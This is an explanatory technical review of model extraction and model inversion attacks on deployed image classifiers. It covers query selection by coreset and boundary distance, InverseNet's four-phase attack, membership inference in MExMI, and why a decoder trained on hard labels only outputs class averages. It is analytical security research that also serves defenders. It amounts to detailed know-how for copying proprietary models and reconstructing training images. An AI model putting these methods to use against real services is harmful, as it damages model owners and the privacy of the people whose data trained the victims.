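# Using model inversion to improve model extraction attacks on deployed classifiers

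## Model extraction, model inversion and how a copy is measured

Model extraction, also called model stealing, is an attack that copies the behaviour of a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and training a second model on its outputs. It threatens the owner's investment in the model. Model inversion works backwards from a model's outputs or internal parameters to inputs like those in its training data, threatening the privacy of the people whose data was used. Since 2021 researchers have also combined the two attacks by reconstructing inputs typical of each class, querying the deployed model with them and retraining the copy on the results.

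The usual target is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the species of a photographed bird. Cloud companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to such models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send an input and receive a prediction. Customers typically pay per query, and the API does not reveal the model's architecture or parameters, as Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*. The deployed classifier is called the victim model and the attacker's copy is called the surrogate, though papers also call the copy a substitute, student, clone or thief model.

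An API may return only the predicted class, such as "grebe", which is called a hard label. It may instead return confidence scores, or soft labels, which give a probability for every class, such as 0.70 for grebe, 0.25 for duck and 0.05 for coot. Scores carry more information because they also include the victim model's probabilities for the classes it did not predict.

The attacker's main expense is the query budget, the total number of inputs sent to the victim. In *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019) assign each query a cost that represents both the provider's fees and its rate limits. Sending more queries also gives the provider more chances to notice the attack.

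Extraction attacks differ in their assumptions as well as their methods. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) collected 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of them about image classifiers, and sorted the image attacks by the data the attacker has. Some attackers have images from the same source as the victim's training data. Others have images of the same subject from another source, a public dataset of unrelated images, or no real images at all. The attacker may or may not know the victim's architecture, and may start the surrogate from a network already trained on photographs. Because of these differences, two attacks with the same query budget can be very unequal tests of a victim's exposure. Few of the papers stated their assumptions, so Oliynyk and colleagues had to infer most of them from the experiments.

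### Extraction and its three standard methods

In its basic form extraction is ordinary supervised training with the victim in the role of the human annotator. The attacker picks a set $S$ of inputs, sends each input $x$ to the victim $f$, records the answer $f(x)$, and looks for the surrogate $\hat f$ that reproduces those answers best:

$$\hat f \approx \arg\min_{g} \sum_{x \in S} L\big(g(x), f(x)\big)$$

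The loss $L$ measures the mismatch between the victim's and the surrogate's answers. A common choice is the cross-entropy $-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$, where $p_k$ is the victim's score for class $k$ and $q_k$ is the surrogate's. With a hard label, one $p_k$ equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so the loss depends only on the surrogate's score for the class the victim names. The formula doesn't use true labels, so the attacker needs no annotators, and the surrogate learns the victim's mistakes along with its correct answers.

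The attack's success then depends on the choice of $S$. Tramèr and colleagues, who defined model extraction in 2016, sent random inputs, which sufficed for simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees. Random inputs work poorly against deep neural networks. Pal and colleagues sent 100,000 images of uniform noise to a victim trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. The surrogate predicted the same class as the victim on 10.6% of test images, about the rate expected from random guessing. The victim had labelled a large share of the noise "frog" and hardly ever used some of the other classes, so the surrogate had almost no examples of those classes to learn from.

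Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, replaced noise with public photographs. Their attacker does not know the victim's architecture, its training data or even what its classes mean. The attacker draws images from a large collection, such as ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, and trains the surrogate on the victim's confidence scores. A random version picks images blindly, so it may send many photographs of dogs to a bird classifier. An adaptive version groups the public images by their existing labels and uses reinforcement learning to shift its queries towards groups that give a high reward. The reward can rise when the victim is confident, when the answers spread over many classes, or when the surrogate's output still differs from the victim's. The public images may have little to do with the victim's task. Only 1% of the 200 bird species in one victim appeared among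 ImageNet's classes, and none of the five grades of diabetic eye disease in another did. Orekondy and colleagues also report a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis API for as little as 30 dollars. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) points out that their attacker has two advantages, since it receives a complete list of probabilities for every query and starts from a publicly available pre-trained network. The method is still used as a benchmark, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) runs it as one of its two test attacks.

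*ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) extracts a model using unlabelled public images and active learning, a family of techniques for deciding which examples are most worth labelling. The attacker queries the victim with a small random batch, a tenth of the budget in the paper's experiments, and trains a first surrogate. Queries to the surrogate don't count against the budget, so the attacker runs it on every remaining public image and uses its predictions to choose the next batch for the victim. After each batch, the attacker retrains the surrogate from scratch. The choice can favour images about which the surrogate is least certain, images whose predicted scores lie farthest from those of images already queried, or images that a tiny change would push into another class. The attack works when the victim returns only hard labels, but confidence scores help a good deal. With 10,000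 queries to a CIFAR-10 victim, the surrogate matched the victim on 64.20% of test images when trained on labels and 77.29% when trained on scores.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, wanted something else from a surrogate. Their goal was to make adversarial examples, inputs with a small alteration that causes a classifier to give the wrong class, and they needed a copy only in order to compute the alterations. Their attacker starts from a few seed images, for instance ten of each handwritten digit, obtains hard labels from the victim and trains a first surrogate. It then makes a synthetic image from each existing one:

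$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \cdot \operatorname{sgn}\big(J(x)[y]\big)$$

Here $y$ is the victim's label for $x$, and $J(x)[y]$ lists how the surrogate's score for $y$ changes with each pixel. The formula moves every pixel by a fixed step $\lambda$ in whichever direction raises that score. The attacker has the victim label the new images, retrains the surrogate and repeats. Each round doubles the set, so 100 seeds become 6,400 images after six rounds. Papernot and colleagues therefore added a variant that extends only a random sample of the images in later rounds. They say the technique aims for a surrogate whose class boundaries lie close to the victim's, rather than an accurate one. *D-ADD* (2025) also cites this aim to explain why copies made this way are much less accurate. The aim matters when the method serves as a baseline for attacks with a different goal.

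### Model inversion

Fredrikson and colleagues introduced model inversion in 2014 with a medical case. As Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) recount in *Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, the attack inferred patients' genetic markers from a regression model for the dosing of warfarin, a blood thinner, given the model's output and some of the patients' other attributes. In 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues extended it to face recognition. Their attacker picks a class $y$, here a person, starts from some initial image and alters its pixels step by step to solve

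$$\min_x L\big(f(x), y\big)$$

Inversion adjusts an image, rather than the model's parameters as in training, until the model assigns the image to class $y$ with high confidence. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK* that this search settles on the highest-confidence image near its starting point, so the result depends heavily on where it began. The early methods also worked poorly with deeper networks and colour photographs. Later methods produced much better images by searching only among the outputs of an image generator.

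The attacker needs the gradient of the loss to know which way to alter each pixel, and computing it directly requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's parameters. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the resulting scores or labels. Fredrikson and colleagues drew this distinction for inversion in their 2015 work. It also applies to extraction, where the attacker is assumed to have only black-box access to the model being copied.

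An attacker who lacks the victim's gradient can estimate it from many queries or search without it. In 2019, Yang and colleagues instead trained a separate network, the inversion model, to turn a classifier's output back into an image. Wen and colleagues describe this arrangement as an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an input and the other rebuilds it. The victim is the compressing network and stays unchanged, while the attacker trains the rebuilding network on images paired with the outputs the victim returns for them in ordinary queries. An attacker who already has a surrogate can also run white-box inversion on it, because they hold all of its parameters. Pal and colleagues, in the 2019 preprint, count this among the motives for stealing a model.

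Some researchers object that inversion recovers only a representative image for each class, never an actual training example. Wen and colleagues report this objection in a discussion of privacy, where it matters because a blurred composite of a person's photographs exposes less than any one of them. It matters less for model extraction, because the attacker needs inputs whose labels help train the surrogate, and these don't have to be the original photographs.

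### Why join the two attacks

An evaluator scores the surrogate on images like those in the victim's training data. Queries far from that data show how the victim behaves on inputs outside the test, so the surrogate has to extrapolate from them to the test images. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2021) start from this problem in *InverseNet*, the first paper to combine the two attacks. They argue that the best queries would resemble the original training set as closely as possible, and that adding images from a very different public dataset may bring only small gains. An attacker in the strict setting has no images from the victim's domain, but can use inversion to generate some.

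The older experiments support this idea indirectly. The CIFAR-10 surrogate learned nothing from noise, but when trained on 30,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, it agreed with the victim on 76.8% of test images. Papernot and colleagues also found that surrogates trained on Gaussian noise failed to learn, and suspected that the noise did not represent the victim's inputs. But these results only compare noise with photographs, so they don't show whether a reconstructed input helps a surrogate more than another real photograph would. A reconstructed input can also look less like a photograph than anything in ImageNet does.

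The ActiveThief experiments also give a reason for doubt. When Pal and colleagues replaced ImageNet with a less diverse public dataset, agreement between the surrogate and the victim was consistently worse. Variety evidently matters as well as resemblance, and plain inversion yields only one typical image per class. A reconstructed input also gives the attacker no new information about the victim, since the attacker computed it from earlier answers and public images. Any new information must come from the victim's answer to it. If the attacker reconstructs a stop sign and the victim labels it "stop sign", the pair is useful only to the extent that the surrogate would have got it wrong or been unsure. Combining the attacks could plausibly help, but how much it helps has to be tested by experiment and depends on what one counts as a good copy.

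### Accuracy, agreement and transferability

Oliynyk and colleagues list three measures in common use. For $N$ test images $x_i$ with true classes $y_i$, and with $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, the surrogate's accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat f(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

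Agreement is the share on which surrogate and victim predict the same class, right or wrong:

$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)\big]$$

Suppose that an evaluator runs both models on 1,000 test images and finds the following.

| Outcome | Images | Surrogate correct | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 840 | 840 | 840 |
| Only the victim right | 60 | 0 | 0 |
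| Only the surrogate right | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Both wrong, same wrong class | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Both wrong, different wrong classes | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 880 | 870 |

The surrogate's accuracy is 88%, against 90% for the victim, and its agreement with the victim is 87%. The 40 images that only the surrogate gets right count toward its accuracy but not its agreement, and the 30 shared mistakes count toward its agreement but not its accuracy. With the same two accuracies, agreement could range from 78%, if the two models never erred on the same image, to 98%, if the surrogate repeated all of the victim's errors and added 20 of its own.

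Accuracy matters to someone who wants to sell a rival service and has no use for the victim's errors, while agreement is the better measure of how much of the victim's particular behaviour has leaked. Neither figure means much without a baseline. If 95% of the test images belong to one class and the victim labels all of those correctly, a surrogate that always predicts that class agrees with the victim at least 95% of the time. ActiveThief measures agreement on the victim's own held-out test data, which the attacker in that setting never has. An owner assessing a classifier can compute this figure, but a real attacker would have to estimate it.

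Transferability concerns adversarial examples. Take $N$ altered images $x'_i$, each of which changes the surrogate's prediction, so that $\hat f(x'_i) \neq \hat f(x_i)$. Transferability is the share that also changes the victim's:

$$\text{Transferability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x'_i) \neq f(x_i)\big]$$

Some papers, such as those by Papernot and colleagues and by Pal and colleagues, count how many of all the altered test images the victim misclassifies, including images that failed to fool the surrogate.

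A surrogate with low accuracy can still produce adversarial examples that fool the victim. Papernot and colleagues tested their method on a digit classifier that they had trained for the purpose through MetaMind, an online deep-learning service. A surrogate seeded with 150 images from a standard test set reached 81.20% accuracy, and the victim misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with it. A surrogate seeded with 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad reached only 67.00% accuracy, yet the victim misclassified 78.72% of its adversarial examples. These transfer rates also depend on how much the attacker may alter each image. Both came from changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. When Pal and colleagues reimplemented the Papernot method against their own digit classifier and allowed changes of up to 0.25, they measured a transfer rate of 40.28%. The victims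 and the surrogates' training also differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to the size of the change alone, but it is a good reason not to assume that a transfer rate from one paper will hold in another.

### Two meanings of fidelity

Many papers call agreement "fidelity". Zhao and colleagues define fidelity as a measure of how closely the substitute model matches its target, and Oliynyk and colleagues use the term for the agreement formula above. Papers on model inversion also use the term for images. Fang and colleagues call reconstructed inputs high-fidelity when they closely resemble the private training images. A combined attack involves both quantities, so a claim of "higher fidelity" could refer to either.

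For images, the simplest measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixels of a reconstructed input $\hat x$ and a real image $x$ with $n$ pixel values:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\hat x_j - x_j)^2$$

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same error in decibels, relative to the largest possible pixel value $M$:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

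PSNR rises as MSE falls. For inputs scaled from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.01 gives a PSNR of 20 decibels, and an MSE of 0.001 gives 30. Gong and colleagues use both measures to judge their reconstructed inputs and agreement to judge the surrogate. However, Wen and colleagues find no consensus on how to score reconstructions.

Pixel error is a particularly doubtful measure when the aim is a better surrogate. The single image with the lowest average squared error against all the training images of a class is their pixel-by-pixel mean, which is a grey smear for photographs of varied objects. Such an image can score well on MSE and PSNR even if the victim assigns it to the wrong class.

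## Choosing which inputs to send to the victim

*InverseNet* describes an attack in four phases. First, the attacker queries the victim with a varied subset of a public dataset and trains a surrogate on the labels. Second, the attacker uses the surrogate to find public images that are far from its decision boundaries. Third, the attacker sends those images to the victim, trains an inversion model on the victim's outputs and reconstructs an input for each class. Finally, the attacker queries the victim with the reconstructed inputs and variations of them, and retrains the surrogate on the outputs.

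Every phase except the second uses part of the query budget. The attacker knows nothing about the victim's architecture or training data and receives only hard labels, so all inputs come from the public dataset until the inversion model exists. The experiments used victims trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and CIFAR-10. The attacker used images of handwritten letters against the MNIST classifier and ImageNet photographs against the other two.

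### Covering the public dataset with a coreset

At the start, the attacker has no surrogate to guide the choice and can send only a small part of the public dataset. The images need to be varied, because a thousand photographs of dogs would reveal little about how the victim classifies ships. InverseNet therefore sends a coreset, a small subset chosen so that every image in the full dataset is close to one in the subset. Sener and Savarese (2017) proposed this technique in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* to reduce the number of images that people have to label.

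The attacker draws a few seed images at random and treats them as centres. The next image to join them is the one whose nearest centre is farthest away:

$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{x \in P \setminus C}\; \min_{c \in C} \lVert x - c \rVert_1$$

Here $P$ is the public dataset, $C$ is the set of centres chosen so far, and $\lVert x - c \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixels. The inner minimum gives each image's distance to its nearest centre, and the outer maximum picks the image for which this distance is largest.

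Suppose each image is a single number, the dataset is 0, 1, 2, 6 and 10, and the attacker starts from 0. The attacker first chooses 10, the point farthest from 0. Now 1 and 2 are still nearest to 0, at distances of 1 and 2, but 6 is nearest to 10, at a distance of 4, so the attacker chooses 6 next. Every point is then within 2 of a chosen point, and no other pair of points added to 0 would achieve this.

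This greedy procedure doesn't always find the best subset, but its largest remaining distance is never more than twice the smallest achievable one. Sener and Savarese also proved, under some assumptions, that this distance limits how much worse a model can do on the whole dataset than on the labelled subset. An extra label lowers their bound only if it shrinks that distance.

InverseNet adds images in batches of $K$ per round, but its description is unclear about when the centres are updated. In the text, each chosen image joins the centres before the next choice, while the formulas appear to update the centres only at the end of a round. On the five points above, a batch of two gives 10 and 6 either way. If the dataset also contained 9, updating after each choice would still give 10 and 6, but updating only at the end of the round would give 10 and 9, which are nearly duplicates, and leave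 6 at a distance of 3 from its nearest centre. Sener and Savarese update the centres after every choice.

The choice of distance probably matters more. Sener and Savarese compared images by their activations in a late layer of the network, and Pal and colleagues, who use the same greedy rule as one option in ActiveThief, compared the surrogate's predicted scores. InverseNet's formula compares the images themselves. This needs no model, but pixel distance is a crude measure of content. Two photographs of the same dog can be far apart if one is darker or shifted by a few pixels, so a coreset chosen this way may use queries on images with unusual lighting. Unusual images are a known weakness of the greedy rule under any distance, since it picks the images farthest from everything else early. Sener and Savarese's more elaborate version can leave a small number of outliers uncovered.

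Their bound also assumes that the unlabelled images come from the same source as the test images. This holds in ordinary active learning but not for an attacker with a public dataset. A good coreset of ImageNet covers ImageNet but may contain very few images that resemble a traffic sign.

### High-confidence selection

For the second selection the attacker looks for images that the victim would place firmly in one class. InverseNet measures this by how much an image has to change before its label does. For an image $x$ and the first surrogate $\hat f$, the quantity is the length of the smallest change $r$ that alters the prediction:

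$$d(x) = \min_r \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat f(x + r) \neq \hat f(x)$$

The attacker computes $d(x)$ for the public images, sorts them and keeps the ones with the largest values. These are the high-confidence samples.

For a linear classifier with two classes, $d(x)$ has an exact formula. If the classifier decides by the sign of $w \cdot x + b$, the shortest way to change the label is to move straight towards the boundary, and the distance is

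$$d(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert_2}$$

If $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$, then $\lVert w \rVert_2 = 5$. The formula gives a distance of $|9 + 16 - 5| / 5 = 4$ for the point $(3, 4)$ and $|3 + 4 - 5| / 5 = 0.4$ for the point $(1, 1)$. Both points are in the same class, but the first is ten times as far from the boundary, so the attacker would keep $(3, 4)$ and discard $(1, 1)$.

A neural network's boundary is curved and has no such formula. InverseNet follows *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which approximates the distance step by step. At each step, the algorithm uses the network's gradients to build a linear classifier that matches the network near the current image, then moves the image to the closest boundary of that classifier. It repeats this from the new position until the predicted class changes. It then extends the total movement by 2% to push the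 image across the network's boundary, because the image might otherwise stop exactly on it. The total distance moved is the estimate of $d(x)$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that the procedure may not find the shortest route, although the changes it found in their tests were very small.

Despite its name, the "high-confidence" ranking uses distance to the decision boundary, not the probability that the surrogate assigns to its prediction. *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks* (Ducoffe and Precioso, 2018) explains that this probability can mislead because a network may assign a high probability to a class even when a tiny change to the image would change the answer. Distance to the boundary detects such cases.

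The attacker ranks images with the surrogate because ranking them with the victim would take too many queries. Even if the victim returned confidence scores, getting one score for each ImageNet photograph would take 1.2 million queries, while InverseNet's budgets run from 1,000 to 30,000. If the victim returned only hard labels, the attacker would need many queries per image to locate the boundary. Computing the surrogate's gradients takes time but no victim queries. On a 2015 laptop, DeepFool took 220 milliseconds per image with a small CIFAR-10 network, so ranking 100,000 images would have taken about six hours. The attacker also drops any selected image that was already in the coreset, since the victim has labelled it.

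The saving depends on the first surrogate's decision boundaries roughly matching the victim's. InverseNet calls this reasonable because the surrogate has already learned something about the victim. But the first surrogate is trained on only part of a small query budget, and ActiveThief's CIFAR-10 surrogates still disagreed with the victim on more than a third of test images after 10,000 hard-label queries. A poor surrogate can place an image deep inside its "truck" region when the victim only narrowly classifies it as a ship. The victim then labels it "ship", so the attacker doesn't train on a false label, but has used a query on an untypical ship. If such mistakes are common, the selection may be little better than random.

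A poor surrogate could also unbalance the classes in the selection. InverseNet ranks images across the whole public dataset, with no stated quota for each class. If the surrogate assigns too large a region to one traffic sign, images of that class could fill most of the selection while other classes get few or none. The inversion model trains on the selected images, so it cannot learn what a class looks like if none of its images are selected.

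### The test against random selection

To check whether the ranking helps, *InverseNet* compares inversion models trained on high-confidence samples with ones trained on the same number of randomly chosen public images. It measures the mean squared error between the reconstructed inputs and the victim's training images. With 10,000 queries, the errors were as follows, in units of $10^{-5}$.

| Victim | High-confidence samples | Random images | Reduction in error |
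|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.52 | 16.23 | 29% |
| GTSRB | 16.51 | 17.38 | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.46 | 12.56 | 1% |

High-confidence selection gave a lower error than random selection on all three victims and at every budget tested, from 5,000 to 30,000 queries. The effect was large on MNIST, where an inversion model trained on 5,000 high-confidence samples had an error of 12.53, while one trained on 30,000 random images had an error of 14.58. The evidence from the other two victims is much weaker. On CIFAR-10, 10,000 high-confidence samples did as well as 25,000 random images, but the number of images hardly affected the error there, since raising the number of random images from 5,000 to 30,000 lowered it by only about 1%.

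The public datasets may explain the difference between victims. A handwritten letter that a digit classifier labels a zero with high confidence is probably an O, which looks much like a zero. An ImageNet photograph that a classifier labels a ship with high confidence can show any ship from any angle, so its pixels needn't resemble those of the ships in the victim's training set. InverseNet doesn't test this explanation, which could be done by attacking the digit classifier with photographs.

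The ratios between the errors are more informative than the absolute values, which are hard to interpret. If pixels ran from 0 to 1 and the error were an ordinary average over pixels, the CIFAR-10 figure would correspond to a PSNR of about 39 decibels, which is close to a perfect copy. A handful of typical images per class could not match thousands of varied photographs that well, so InverseNet probably scaled the error in some other way.

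InverseNet also compares random and high-confidence selection only by the pixel error of the reconstructed images. It does not train a final surrogate with each method and compare the surrogates' agreement with the victim. A 29% reduction in pixel error may improve the surrogate considerably or hardly at all, and a 1% reduction seems unlikely to matter.

### Images near the boundary

Most query selection methods choose the images that InverseNet discards. Ducoffe and Precioso also ranked unlabelled images by their DeepFool distance, but labelled those with the smallest distances. They reasoned that a label is useful when it could change the model. If an image is far from the boundary and already correctly classified, its label only confirms the model's prediction. An image close to the boundary could belong on either side, so its label helps locate the boundary. In their tests on digits,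 sketches, and photographs of shoes and bags, this rule always beat random selection.

Pal and colleagues adopted it as ActiveThief's DeepFool strategy, in which the attacker sends the victim the original images, not the perturbed ones. In the linear example above, this attacker would send $(1, 1)$ and discard $(3, 4)$. The images closest to the boundary may all be alike, so Pal and colleagues also tried a combined strategy that shortlists images near the boundary and then applies the greedy coreset rule to the shortlist.

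They compared the strategies using hard labels and a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim. With 20,000 queries, the surrogate's agreement with the victim was as follows.

| Selection by Pal and colleagues | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.90% | 71.38% | 79.49% |
| Most uncertain scores | 96.77% | 72.99% | 80.07% |
| Coreset rule | 96.47% | 72.97% | 83.59% |
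| Nearest the boundary | 96.84% | 71.52% | 83.43% |
| Nearest the boundary, then coreset rule | 97.65% | 73.47% | 84.29% |

The combined strategy performed best on all three victims here, and in 8 of the 15 image experiments across all budgets. The coreset rule alone was best in five and the boundary rule alone in two. On CIFAR-10, the boundary rule did worse than random selection at both 10,000 and 15,000 queries. On GTSRB, it was ahead by five percentage points at 10,000 queries but by only 0.14 points at 30,000. Choosing images close to the boundary seems to help mainly when something else keeps them varied. Sener and Savarese similarly found that uncertainty-based selection did worse than random selection because the images in each batch were too similar.

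Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, tested something close to InverseNet's preference for a different reason. Their defence makes users do more computation for queries that reveal more about the victim, so they considered an attacker who limits this computation by sending only the inputs on which the surrogate's scores are most certain. In most cases the surrogates were less accurate. With public images, the nearest comparison is the CopyCat attack, which draws from the same images without ranking them and trains on labels. On MNIST, the surrogate's accuracy was 91.0% with the most certain inputs and 93.2% with CopyCat. The corresponding figures were 86.3% and 87.6% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and 70.9% and 75% on CIFAR-10.

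These results don't contradict InverseNet, because the two attacks use the selected images differently. Dziedzic and colleagues trained the surrogate on them directly, and it learned little from the labels of confidently classified images. InverseNet uses them to train the inversion model, which has to learn what a class typically looks like. An image halfway between a cat and a dog is a poor example of either class, though its label might improve the surrogate by helping to show the shape of the boundary.

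Later extraction attacks have mostly continued to choose inputs on which models are uncertain or disagree. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes two such attacks from 2024. *Army of Thieves* trains several surrogates and chooses images on which they disagree, while *MARICH* combines uncertainty with a measure of how far the surrogate's outputs differ from the victim's. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) uses a generator to make its own images and searches for those about which the victim itself is most uncertain.

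### Guessing which images the victim was trained on

An attacker who selects images by distance to the boundary or for variety still doesn't know whether they resemble the victim's training data. *MExMI* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with membership inference, an attack that estimates whether an input was in a model's training set. It works because models tend to respond differently to examples they were trained on, often with more confident scores. Unlike model inversion, which generates images, membership inference can only assess images the attacker already has.

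MExMI adds membership inference to ActiveThief's cycle of querying and retraining. After each batch of queries, the attacker estimates which images the victim trained on and gives those images five times the weight of the others when training the surrogate. The attacker then runs membership inference on the surrogate, which requires no queries to the victim, removes unlikely members from the remaining pool, and chooses the next batch from that pool using one of ActiveThief's strategies. When the query budget runs out, the attacker trains the surrogate further on the suspected members that the victim never labelled, using semi-supervised learning, which learns from labelled and unlabelled data together.

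With 16,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 victim, MExMI raised agreement from 82.93% to 94.07% when both attacks used the boundary strategy, and from 86.26% to 94.06% when both used the coreset rule. However, the attacker's pool of 150,000 images included all 50,000 of the victim's training images. Xiao and colleagues used this mixture partly to measure how well membership inference worked. Assuming that the attacker has the training images is realistic for a victim trained on public data, but InverseNet's setting rules it out.

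Xiao and colleagues also tested a pool with no training images. Agreement under the boundary strategy then rose from 76.30% to 79.11%, a gain of under three points instead of eleven. Filtering the pool without the other steps lowered agreement to 74.23%. They suggest that the filter found no real members, discarded most of the pool and left too few images to choose from. Membership inference is therefore useful to an attacker who has some of the training images but doesn't know which ones they are. An attacker who has none has more reason to try inversion.

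Xiao and colleagues left InverseNet out of their experiments, partly because it performed similarly to ActiveThief at a budget of 16,000 queries. They also regard the approaches as complementary, since an attacker could use membership inference to choose real images and inversion to make new ones.

### The pool and the selection rule

The same experiments allow us to compare the effects of the rule and the pool. When Xiao and colleagues kept the boundary strategy fixed and made the victim's training images a third of the pool, agreement without membership inference rose from 76.30% to 82.93%. In the 20,000-query results from Pal and colleagues, the best rule beat random selection by 1.8 to 4.8 points.

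The two sets of experiments differ, so comparing them gives only a rough guide. The boundary strategy reached 68.37% agreement on CIFAR-10 with 15,000 queries in one paper and 76.30% with 16,000 in the other, even when the pool contained no training images. Xiao and colleagues used a different victim architecture and gave the attacker confidence scores. Wen and colleagues decline to rank extraction methods across papers because of such differences.

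Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, set out to separate these factors and concluded that access to data from the victim's own domain matters more than the selection rule. They illustrate why with a classifier whose boundary is a straight line through the origin. An attacker can recover the line from any two points on it, even in regions that no ordinary user would query. If the boundary bends outside the region of normal use, an attacker learns little about the part that matters from points out there. An attacker who doesn't know where normal use begins and ends has to map the whole boundary, which takes at least six points instead of two if there is one bend on each side.

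To test the idea on real classifiers, Shafran and colleagues built victims that send unfamiliar inputs to a second model with different boundaries. To succeed against these victims, an attacker needed either data from the victim's domain or far more queries. This result supports InverseNet's aim of querying with inputs that resemble the training set, but it also shows a weakness in the attack. The attacker has to train both the first surrogate and the inversion model on the victim's answers to public images. If those answers contain little information about how the victim behaves on its own domain, careful selection cannot add it, and the reconstructed inputs will probably be poor as well.

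## Reconstructing inputs and retraining the surrogate

By this stage the attacker has several thousand public images that the first surrogate places far from any decision boundary. The attacker sends them to the victim model and trains the inversion model on its outputs. *InverseNet* adapts this method from Yang, Chang and Liang's *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (2019). They designed it as a privacy attack to recover people's photographs from a face classifier, not to copy the classifier.

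### The victim as a fixed encoder

Yang and colleagues treat the victim as the fixed encoder of an autoencoder and the inversion model as its decoder. One of their victims took a 64×64-pixel greyscale photograph of a face and output 530 scores, one for each person it could recognise. The decoder had to reconstruct the photograph from these scores.

In each training step, the attacker feeds the victim's answer $f(x)$ for a public image $x$ to the decoder $G$, then adjusts the decoder's parameters to reduce the difference between $G(f(x))$ and $x$.

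An attacker can use a trained decoder in two ways. If someone posts a classifier's scores for a private photograph online, the attacker can feed those scores to the decoder and get an approximation of the photograph. Yang and colleagues call this data reconstruction. In training class inference, the attacker instead feeds in a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for one class and a 0 for every other, and the decoder returns a typical image of that class. Model extraction relies on training class inference because the attacker cannot obtain the victim's scores for its private training images.

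A decoder trained on complete lists of scores does badly with a one-hot vector, which looks nothing like the inputs it has learned from. Yang and colleagues therefore truncate the scores during training too, keeping the $m$ largest and setting the rest to zero. With $m = 2$, the scores (0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2, 0.09) become (0.6, 0, 0, 0.2, 0). *InverseNet* sets $m = 1$ and trains the decoder to minimise

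$$\sum_{x \in H} L\big(G(\operatorname{trunc}_1(f(x))),\, x\big)$$

where $H$ is the set of high-confidence samples and $L$ measures the difference between two images. Yang and colleagues use the squared difference. InverseNet calls $L$ "the loss function" and does not specify it further.

The decoder has five blocks built around transposed convolutions, which are layers that enlarge a grid of numbers. In the face decoder, the first block turns the 530 scores into a 4 by 4 grid with 1,024 numbers in each cell. Each later block doubles the grid's height and width, so the final grid is 64 by 64. The last block ends with a sigmoid function, which keeps each pixel between 0 and 1. InverseNet uses the same five-block design.

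### What the decoder can learn from hard labels

InverseNet's objective tightly limits what the decoder can produce when the victim returns only hard labels. The limit is easiest to derive for squared error, the loss Yang and colleagues used.

Suppose that the victim has five classes and puts three of the public images in the second. All three give the decoder the same input, (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). A network returns the same output whenever it receives the same input, so the decoder has to match three different images with a single one. If the three images have the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 at some pixel, an output of $g$ costs

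$$(g - 0.2)^2 + (g - 0.4)^2 + (g - 0.9)^2$$

The slope of this expression is zero at $g = 0.5$, the mean of the three values. The cost there is 0.26, compared with 0.29 at either 0.4 or 0.6. The same argument applies to every pixel. If $e_c$ is the one-hot vector for class $c$ and $H_c$ is the set of public images that the victim put in that class, the decoder's best output is

$$G(e_c) = \frac{1}{|H_c|} \sum_{x \in H_c} x$$

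This is the pixel-by-pixel mean of the attacker's own images. The victim's training data affects it only through how the victim classifies public images.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) described the general result before the attack existed. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, they note that under squared error the best reconstruction is the average of all the natural images that could have produced the given output, and that its blur corresponds to the detail the classifier ignores. They trained decoders on an ImageNet classifier and recovered colours and rough outlines even from its predicted class probabilities. Those probabilities differ from one photograph to the next, so they narrow down the possible images more than a hard label does, which identifies only the class.

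A different loss would change the type of average. With absolute error, for example, the best output is the median, which is 0.4 for the three pixel values above. The output would still depend only on the public images in the class. A real decoder will miss the exact average somewhat, because the classes share most of its parameters and training stops before the optimum. But under these assumptions the decoder essentially computes one average per class, so an attacker with a ten-class victim could get much the same ten pictures by sorting the public images by label and averaging each group.

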